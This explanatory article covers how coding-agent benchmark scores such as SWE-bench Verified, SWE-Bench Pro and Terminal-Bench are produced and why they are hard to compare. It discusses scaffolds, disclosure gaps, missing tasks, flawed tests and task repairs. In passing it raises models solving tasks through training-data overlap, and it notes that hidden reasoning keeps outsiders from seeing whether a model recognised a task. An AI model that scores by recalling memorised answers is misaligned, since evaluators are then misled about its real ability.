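# Comparing coding-agent benchmark scores: contamination, scaffolds and reporting standards

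## How a coding-agent benchmark produces a score

A coding agent is a large language model working inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands in a code repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Companies and researchers compare coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic check for each. The score is usually the share of tasks that an agent completes. Two scores may differ because of the models, but also because of the surrounding programs, the settings, the number of tries, the hardware or the version of the tasks, or because a model trained on the answers.

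### One task from start to score

Many published scores come from SWE-bench or benchmarks that copy its format. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) created SWE-bench's tasks from the history of open-source projects on GitHub by pairing issues (bug reports or feature requests) with the pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved them.

One task, django__django-11099, concerns a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Robert Grosse reported it in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so Django accepted usernames that ended in one. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`.

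The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human solution or the tests. Its patch is the difference between the original repository and its edited copy. The human-written fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, changes `$` to `\Z` in two lines of one file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints it in full. Django's developers kept the opening `^` because it behaves exactly like `\A` in this setting. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would therefore produce a different patch with the same behavior. This should not lower its score, since the grading runs the code and does not compare the text of the patches.

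Grading uses two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. An example is a test that checks that Django rejects a username with a trailing newline. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and they help catch fixes that break something else. One test in Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's tests, checks the sort of related behavior that must keep working, in this case that Django rejects a seven-character password as too short. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed in their fix, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

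The task counts as resolved if the patch applies cleanly and every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit. The benchmark's score is the resolve rate:

resolve rate = tasks resolved ÷ tasks in the benchmark × 100%

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, one more resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points; on one of 89 tasks it adds 1.1.

The Django fix is much smaller than the average for SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of 438,000 lines, a reference patch that edits 33 lines, and 121 tests, of which about nine are fail-to-pass. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.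 Claude 2, the best model in their first evaluation in October 2023, resolved 1.96% of them. It ran without an agent program. A search algorithm picked the files it read, and it had to write its patch in one go. More than half of its patches could not be applied to the code.

### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench has several subsets. SWE-bench Lite, an early and cheaper one, has 300 tasks. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. To create it, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and removed any task in which even one of the three saw a serious flaw (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers judged that an experienced engineer would need under an hour for about 90% of the 500 tasks, and nearly half of the tasks come from Django. The top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI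 stopped reporting results on the benchmark because of remaining flawed tests and training-data overlap (tasks or solutions appearing in a model's training data).

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its reference patches average 107 lines across four files. Each task comes with written requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes to create. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and Scale AI holds back the other 858 to check for overfitting later. A score needs to be reported with its subset, because GPT-5 at high reasoning effort resolved 41.8% of the public tasks in 2025 but only 15.7% of the startup tasks. In its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from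 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Terminal-Bench covers work at a computer's command line more broadly, such as building the Linux kernel or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check whether the agent completed the task, which need not involve patching a repository. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of them and released version 2.1. Version 3.0, also from 2026, is a new, harder set with 74 tasks in its first release. In the Terminal-Bench team's measurements, Anthropic's model Fable 5, running in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

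### What runs during a test

A language model only produces text. A program called the scaffold turns that text into actions. It also supplies the model's tools and prompts, manages the model's context and determines when the work stops. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential open-source scaffold built around a loop in which the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold executes the command and returns the output to the model.

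On the Django task, the loop might go as follows. The scaffold sends the model the issue text, its instructions and a list of commands. The model calls `search_dir` to find the username check, and the scaffold returns a short list of matching files. The model opens `validators.py`, which the scaffold shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time. It then rewrites the two patterns with the `edit` command. If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and returns an explanation. Finally, the model writes and runs a few lines of Python to test a username with a trailing newline, and submits after the username is rejected.

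Much of this depends on the scaffold's design. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each to save space in the model's input. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues also limited it to spending four dollars per task. When it reached that limit, it submitted whatever edits it had made.

The scaffold Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and Terminus 2 sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal session. Both are reference scaffolds, simple programs that testers can use to run every model the same way. Claude Code and Codex are native scaffolds, which developers build for their own models.

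The evaluation harness is separate software that starts the agent on each task, collects the result, runs the hidden tests and adds up the score. Terminal-Bench uses a harness called Harbor, and Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* packages the 500 SWE-bench tasks for the same software. Inconsistent terminology causes confusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the grading software, but many writers use just "harness" for either.

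An attempt is one try at one task, and a run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, including the model's text, its commands and their output. Models' behavior varies, so a second run of the same agent can resolve a somewhat different set of tasks. Some developers therefore report the average of several runs. Others count a task as resolved if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher score.

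### Scores belong to systems

Anthropic notes that testing an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A score therefore applies to a specific combination of model, reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts) and scaffold version. For example, the maintainers of SWE-bench warn that results from releases 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the two releases pick up the model's commands in different ways.

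A leaderboard score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so it can be very misleading to read leaderboards as rankings of models, as people tend to do. In August 2024, the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard had entries for GPT-4 that ranged from 2.7%, with a simple file-retrieval program, to 28.3%, with a scaffold called CodeR, and neither number is a general score for GPT-4.

Comparisons between "open" and "closed" agents have a further complication, because the word can apply to either part of the system. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produces, and run it on their own machines. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's service. Scaffolds, too, may be open-source or closed, and all four combinations occur:

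| | Open-source scaffold | Closed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight model** | Kimi K2 Instruct in SWE-agent: 27.7% (SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks, 2025) | GLM 5.2 in Claude Code: 5.1% (Terminal-Bench 3.0, 2026) |
| **Proprietary model** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent: 43.6% (SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks, 2025) | Grok 4.5 in Cursor CLI: 17.8% (Terminal-Bench 3.0, 2026) |

The scores in the left and right columns come from different benchmarks, so only scores within the same column are based on the same tasks. Outsiders can rebuild and preserve the whole system only when both the model and the scaffold are open. If the model is proprietary, they depend on its owner to keep offering the same version, and if the scaffold is closed, they cannot fully inspect the prompts and tools used to produce the result.

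The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard mixes all of these. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined its 133 entries as of September 2025 and found 82 with open-source code and 51 without. The closed entries had the higher median score, 52.2% against 46.1%. But the entries also differ in their models and dates, and companies with access to the newest models submitted most of the closed ones, so the gap does not show that closed scaffolds work better. Some entries also don't fit the table above. Several systems combine models, including one that paired the proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-weight Qwen2.5, and for 18 entries Martinez and Franch found no information on the model.

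Some leaderboards make it easier to separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. The default view of SWE-bench Verified on the SWE-bench website now shows only models run in mini-SWE-agent, and the testing company Vals AI gave every model the same command-line scaffold. Terminal-Bench names the scaffold beside each model, and Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard lists it in a separate column.

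### Which model, which product or which method

Whether two scores are comparable depends on what the reader wants to learn from them.

A test of which model is stronger should change only the model and keep the scaffold, prompt and limits the same. Deng and colleagues did this by running every model in SWE-agent with one prompt and at most 50 turns. The 16-point gap they found between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 is good evidence of how the two models compare in SWE-agent, but weaker evidence of how they compare in general, because a shared scaffold can suit one model better than another. When Brand and Denain tested models with SWE-agent's tools, they found that some models often could not call the tools correctly, and those attempts failed regardless of the model's ability to fix the bug.

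A team choosing a product will use the model and scaffold together, so each model should run in the scaffold its customers get, with the same tasks, grading, time limits and internet access. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%. These scores are so close that the roughly 40% lower cost of the Codex run may matter more to a buyer. They don't show which company has the better model, because a weaker model in a better scaffold could produce the same result. On the same leaderboard, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 all ran in Claude Code, so the differences among their scores reflect the models more directly, although Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models and not for GLM.

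To test whether a new tool or prompt helps, researchers must keep the model fixed and change only the method. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, first with a plain command line and then with SWE-agent's special commands, and the resolve rate rose from 11.0% to 18.0%. They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time. The rate fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 12.7% when the model saw whole files instead of 100-line windows, which ties much of the gain to particular features.

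A method can also overfit the tasks used to develop it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes an experiment that guards against this by splitting the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test. The starting system, GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus 2, solved 21 of the 36 development tasks, or 58.3%. That score is a sound baseline for later versions of the system on the same 36 tasks, but it is not comparable with a leaderboard score for GPT-5.5 on all 89.

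## Finding out what a published score covers

Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know who ran each test, which system they ran, which tasks it attempted, and how they counted tasks that produced no result. This information is often in a footnote or a separate document, and some of it may not be public.

### Who ran the test

A single table can combine scores from several testers, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Cursor, which makes a coding product, ran its own benchmark in that product, and the company Proximal ran FrontierSWE v2, which has 34 very long engineering tasks, in its own scaffold. For other developers' models, Anthropic copied scores from their publications or from leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, the card therefore lists Anthropic's own score of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 beside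 a copied score of 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests may have used different scaffolds, settings and time limits, so the 16.6-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

Developers have an interest in high scores, so it helps to compare their figures with those on a public leaderboard for the same model. Anthropic reports both figures for two of its models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version with 66 tasks, and on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which has 70 tasks from scientific research. The models ran in Claude Code for all of these scores.

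| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's own runs | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 52.3% (15 attempts per task) | 51.8% (5 attempts) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 42.0% (15 attempts) | 44.5% (5 attempts) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Opus 5 | 29.0% (12 attempts) | 30.0% (3 attempts) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Fable 5 | 24.7% (10 attempts) | 21.4% (3 attempts) |

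The differences range from 0.5 to 3.3 points, and Anthropic's figure is higher in only two of the four rows. Anthropic estimates a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 2 points for its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores and about 4 for the science tasks. These figures show no sign that Anthropic inflated its results. But they cover only two models from one developer, and the shared scaffold made agreement more likely.

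A similar comparison on SWE-Bench Pro is harder. Scale AI's 2025 score of 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from running SWE-agent on the public tasks, but Anthropic's entry of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 lists neither a scaffold nor a subset of the tasks. Some of the rise surely comes from a better model, but a reader can't work out how much from the two publications.

Scores can also change as companies copy them. The Next Web (2026) covered the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 4. The model's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which matches Anthropic's own runs, and 44.5% for Fable 5, which matches the public leaderboard. So Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 11.3 points in OpenAI's table but by 13.8 in Anthropic's runs. OpenAI's figure for Opus 5, 52.6%, matches neither source, perhaps because the leaderboard had changed.

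A model's published score can differ between its developer's report and a competitor's. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives it 68.1% in a comparison table. A reader who finds a score in a competitor's table should look for the page of whoever ran the test and use the figure there.

### Which system the name refers to

A model's name may not identify the system that was tested. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as separate products, but they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. R&D World (2026) explains a similar gap between the previous versions on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If a safety classifier flags something during a Fable 5 attempt, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over,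 so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

Most customers get the model with its safeguards, so Fable's score is the right one for choosing a product, while Mythos's is better evidence of what the model can do. An outside tester may get a third result, because Anthropic's apps switch models automatically but customers who call the model through its programming interface (API) must configure the fallback themselves. Similarly, OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version with that name in Codex and the API.

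Many entries on public leaderboards don't clearly identify a model. Each SWE-bench submission comes with a metadata file, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of July 30, 2026, only 61 of the 134 submissions for SWE-bench Verified (46%) had a single usable model tag in that file. Even the usable tags were inconsistent. Some submitters wrote `claude-sonnet-4` and others `claude-4-sonnet` for the same model, and some entries had a web address where the name should be.

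Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, read the records again in November, when there were 168 runs, and excluded two with damaged result files. Of the remaining 166 runs, 34 did not disclose a model and 23 used several, leaving 109 (66%) with one disclosed model. This doesn't show that the records had improved since July, because Bulut used different counting rules from Liu and colleagues and his data included newer runs.

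Correct model and scaffold names may not be enough to identify what a score covers. Liu and colleagues found three submissions that all paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the agent of the software company EPAM. The submissions resolved 198 (39.6%), 277 (55.4%) and 314 (62.8%) of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold changed between submissions. Bulut adds that runs with the same labels may also differ in how many attempts the agent had. A usable record therefore needs the model and scaffold names, the scaffold's version, the date and the number of attempts.

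### Which tasks count

Testers don't always calculate the resolve rate over the full benchmark. The research organization Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems.

Suppose that an agent resolves 330 of those 477 tasks. If the tester leaves the other 23 out, the score is 330 ÷ 477, or 69.2%. If the tester counts them as failures, it is 330 ÷ 500, or 66.0%. The score on the full benchmark could have been as high as 353 ÷ 500, or 70.6%, if the agent had resolved all 23. In general, for an agent that resolves *r* tasks on a benchmark of *N* tasks, *m* of which have no result:

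r ÷ N ≤ score on the full benchmark ≤ (r + m) ÷ N

Leaving out the missing tasks amounts to assuming that the agent would have resolved them at the same rate as the rest. This may be too generous, since tasks that are hard to set up could also be hard to solve. The 3.2-point gap between 69.2% and 66.0% is larger than the 2.8-point range of the eight highest entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in July 2026, which scored from 76.4% to 79.2%.

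If both testers publish their results task by task, a reader can recompute both scores on the tasks that both systems attempted. If they publish only totals, the reader can still use the formula to check whether the missing tasks could reverse the ranking of the two systems.

Testers have different rules for missing results. The SWE-bench leaderboard counts a task as unresolved if the agent did not attempt it or produced no patch. For its own benchmark pages, Epoch AI reruns failed requests until almost no errors remain. But in an experiment on companies that host models, it counted a request as a failure after three unsuccessful retries, because it wanted to measure how much hosts' errors lowered scores.

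Some exclusions have a good reason. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a compiled copy. Anthropic dropped 34 of them because the original program itself passed less than 90% of the hidden tests. For the other 166, it ignored any test that the original failed, and it removed the usual six-hour time limit. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. Both scores cover the same 166 tasks, so the missing tasks don't distort the comparison, but neither score is comparable with one from all 200.

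Result files can also be wrong. Of the 168 SWE-bench Verified runs that Bulut read, 41 had a resolve rate in their metadata, which he compared with the rate in the task-by-task file. In 39 cases the two agreed to within a percentage point. The metadata for a run of Gemini 3 Pro gave 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unresolved. For a run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the metadata gave 52.8% and the file gave a rate of 10.2%. Both runs used the reference scaffold mini-SWE-agent, which should have made the models comparable, but a researcher who relied on the files would have badly underrated both. The other 127 runs had no stated rate to check.

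### What developers disclose with their scores

The following table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI report alongside some of their recent coding scores. The details come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra, both published in September 2026.

| Model, benchmark and score | Scaffold | Reasoning effort | Sampling settings | Attempts per task | Tasks | Internet access |
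|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, SWE-Bench Pro: 81.2% | Not given | Maximum | Default | 5 | Not given | Not given |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0: 55.8% | Claude Code, bare mode | Maximum | Default | 15 | 66 | Not given |
| Fable 5.1, ProgramBench: 87.6% | Mini-SWE-agent | Maximum | Default | 5 | 166 of 200 | Not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9% | Not given | Whichever scored highest | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
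| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 1.1 Extended: 64.5% | Not given, but extra prompt published | Whichever scored highest | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic discloses more, but unevenly. Its Terminal-Bench entry gives enough detail for another tester to set up a similar run, except for the exact version of Claude Code. Its SWE-Bench Pro entry does not, although more readers will probably quote that score. OpenAI states that it ran its models in its research environment or through its API, and that their output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the prompts and tools differ. It also reports the best score at any effort level. OpenAI chooses that score after seeing the results, which can favor a model it tested at many levels over one with a single published score.

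A footnote can affect how to read a close result. Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch, and it penalizes changes to files outside the task. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and published the text. OpenAI says the instruction resembles part of the standard Codex prompt and was not optimized for the benchmark. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported the score without it. OpenAI's table has GPT-6 Astra at 64.5% and Fable 5.1 at 63.6%. Since only GPT-6 Astra had the extra instruction, its 0.9-point lead is not good evidence that it is the better model.

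The details may also be in a different document from the score. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 gives the model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) and the effort level, but refers readers to the system card for the method. System cards can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated June 9, lists corrections made two days later. Anthropic had put the wrong model name on figures in three sections and given the wrong effort level for one benchmark. Anyone who copies a score should therefore also note the document's date.

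### What the leaderboards require

The SWE-bench leaderboard gives outsiders more detail than most release notes do. The maintainers publish each submission's metadata file and its result on every task, all from one official evaluation harness, so anyone can recompute the scores or compare two systems task by task. But the metadata has no standard form for naming the model or scaffold, and some results are less detailed. Liu and colleagues had to exclude 10 of 22 submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with screenshots and other images, because the records for those submissions gave only the total number of resolved tasks.

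Terminal-Bench 2.0 has stricter conditions for running the agent. According to Bulut, every submission runs in the same evaluation harness, with five attempts at each task. Submitters can still choose the scaffold. Epoch AI notes that some scaffolds set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways a tester cannot control or even see. Two entries for the same model may therefore differ in reasoning effort without any record of it.

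When each task is attempted five times, some of the results can also be missing. Bulut's data include 62,682 attempts from 143 runs, about 1.5% fewer than the 63,635 that 143 complete runs would have with 89 tasks and five attempts at each. If an agent succeeds in three of four recorded attempts and the fifth is missing, its success rate on that task is 75% if missing attempts are excluded and 60% if they count as failures.

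Websites that reproduce a leaderboard may apply further rules. Epoch AI takes its Terminal-Bench scores from the official 2.0 leaderboard. Its chart shows every submission, but its ranking lists only the best-performing scaffold for each model, so a model that many teams have submitted has more chances at a high score in the ranking than a model with one entry.

### What outsiders can rerun

With an open-weight model, outsiders can keep a copy of the weights and test exactly the same model years later. They can also choose the scaffold, record everything the model writes, and repeat the test as often as they can afford. But the weights don't reveal what the model was trained on, so they aren't enough to establish whether it had seen the answers.

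The same model weights can produce different scores depending on which company hosts them. Most testers rent access to large open-weight models from a hosting company. Epoch AI ran several of these models, including GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs per host. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short. One route through Amazon's service lost the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones.

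GPQA-Diamond is not a coding benchmark, and such errors could have a larger or smaller effect on an agent that makes dozens of requests per task. Epoch AI also mentions that the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and a common standard format on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. A report of a score for an open-weight model should therefore name the host, or the software and hardware that the tester used to run the weights. The developer's own service, if there is one, can serve as a reference point.

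Outsiders can test a proprietary model only while its owner offers it. Anthropic announced that access to Fable 5 had become unavailable, and later that it was back. In between, nobody who relied on the public service could have repeated a Fable 5 score. The owner may also change the safeguards, default settings or surrounding software without changing the model's name. If the service returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, outsiders cannot check the full reasoning for signs that the model recognized a task.

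Owners of proprietary models can make their scores much easier to check without releasing the weights by publishing the exact model version, the test dates, the settings, and the patch and test result for every attempt. Other people could then confirm the grading and the denominator by applying the patches and running the hidden tests themselves, even after the model is no longer available. To confirm that the model produced the patches under the stated conditions, outsiders would need to rerun the same system or have an independent tester present when the developer runs it.

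## Matching the benchmark version and its grading rules

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests, because maintainers, and sometimes outside testers, rewrite instructions, remove tasks and correct the grading after a benchmark is released. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 gives Fable 5.1 a score of 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the same model scored 99.1% on a repaired version of the public tasks, at a lower reasoning effort. Much of the difference comes from the changes to the test, so the higher score should not be read as progress.

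### Tests that reject correct patches

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict, because they enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the issue in pylint-dev__pylint-4551 asks for automatically generated diagrams of Python code to include type hints, such as the `str` in `a: str = None`. The original developers wrote a helper function for this, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that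 name, the tests stop with an import error and the task counts as unresolved.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they checked behavior the agent had no instruction to change. In sympy__sympy-18199, the issue reports that the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the report about the missing root. According to OpenAI, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

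The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because they were hard, and such a sample will contain a disproportionate share of tasks with impossible tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

An agent that failed all 82 tasks with flawed tests could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Flawed tests may therefore have accounted for many of the top systems' remaining failures. But the limit isn't absolute, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of training-data overlap.

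### Tests that accept wrong patches

An audit of failed tasks is unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because weak tests let incorrect patches pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by examining patches that had passed, taken from the SWE-bench leaderboards of December 2024. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran them on both the reference patch and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been insufficient.

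In one such task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn must handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values. A patch by an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only x had a missing value. Yu and colleagues also corrected the program that reads the test logs, which had treated some printed messages as test names. With both changes, they found 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite.

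Errors of this kind can affect ranks as well as scores. On a benchmark of *N* tasks, a system's corrected score is:

corrected score = (recorded passes − wrong patches that passed + correct patches that failed) ÷ N

If the corrections remove the same number of passes from every system, all the scores fall and the order stays the same. The order changes when a higher-ranked system loses more passes than a lower-ranked one and the difference exceeds the gap between their scores. Amazon Q Developer Agent led the old SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 275 tasks (55.0%), and devlo was second with 271 (54.2%). Seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's were wrong, so the two tied at 268 tasks (53.6%) after the corrections.

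Rank changed for 11 of 45 entries on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite, but no Lite entry lost more than 2.7 points or moved more than three places. Most of the swaps were between systems whose scores were already too close to show which was better.

### The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after a second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Codex-based agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

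OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Unlike the 59.4% from February, it is meant to apply to all the public tasks. It could be too low, because the reviewers checked only the tasks the filter had flagged. The two reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers named these as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and removed 89, a total of 480 (66%). The new version has 642 tasks. The table lists the main fault in each task they repaired or removed.

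| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests check something that the instruction leaves out | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the requested change | Too high | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or the task's environment is faulty | Too low | 228 | 19 |
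| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The 66% and OpenAI's 30% are compatible because they count different things. Of the 391 repaired tasks, 223 needed changes only to their grading files, often just to run the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. Many of those tasks would have graded most patches correctly before the repair.

The engineers avoided making the tests easier. If a hidden test checked a behavior that the instruction left out, they added the behavior to the instruction. If the test itself was faulty, they usually removed the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is good evidence that the new instruction is sufficient, but it doesn't prove that the tests accept every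 correct approach.

Scores on the new version run from 87.2% for Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent to 99.4% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, which failed four tasks. Dan and colleagues also selected a Hard subset of 51 tasks, on which the same systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% on the full set and 58.8% on the Hard subset.

One task from Flipt, an open-source program for switching software features on and off, shows how a grade can change while the patch stays the same. The agent has to replace an old configuration setting with a new one, and any correct patch also updates a sample configuration file, `advanced.yml`. The hidden tests come as a patch that edits the same file. The old grading software left the agent's version of the file in place, so the test patch could not be applied and the task counted as failed. The new software first restores every file that the test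 patch edits, so the tests ran and Opus 5's unchanged patch passed. On the old version, 44 runs of Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because of such conflicts.

In other tasks, the repair changed what the agents wrote. A task from the security scanner Vuls asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac. When a program's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires `Sample` for an application stored in `Sample.app`. The old instruction didn't say to drop `.app`, and every system failed. After Dan and colleagues added this detail, all five systems they compared solved the task. Regrading the old patches could not have produced this result, because those patches return the wrong name under the new instruction.

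Removing tasks also raises scores even when the agents haven't improved. A system that scored 80.3% on the original 731 tasks resolved 587 of them. If all 89 removed tasks were among its failures, it would score 91.4% on the remaining 642. The actual effect is probably smaller, because some of the removed tasks had weak tests and were easy to pass. Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access while the agents worked, which would tend to lower scores.

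### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

The May 2026 revision of Terminal-Bench allows a more direct measurement, because testers ran the same models in the same scaffolds on both versions. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the faults in the 28 tasks that they and the other maintainers corrected. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight did not provide enough time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

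Even two scores on version 2.0 may not come from the same test if one tester ran it in November 2025 and the other in April 2026, because outside changes may have broken a task between the two runs.

Terminal-Bench gives results for 14 combinations of model and scaffold, 12 of which scored higher on version 2.1. These are some of them:

| Model and scaffold | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change in points |
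|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI | 47.4% | 56.9% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

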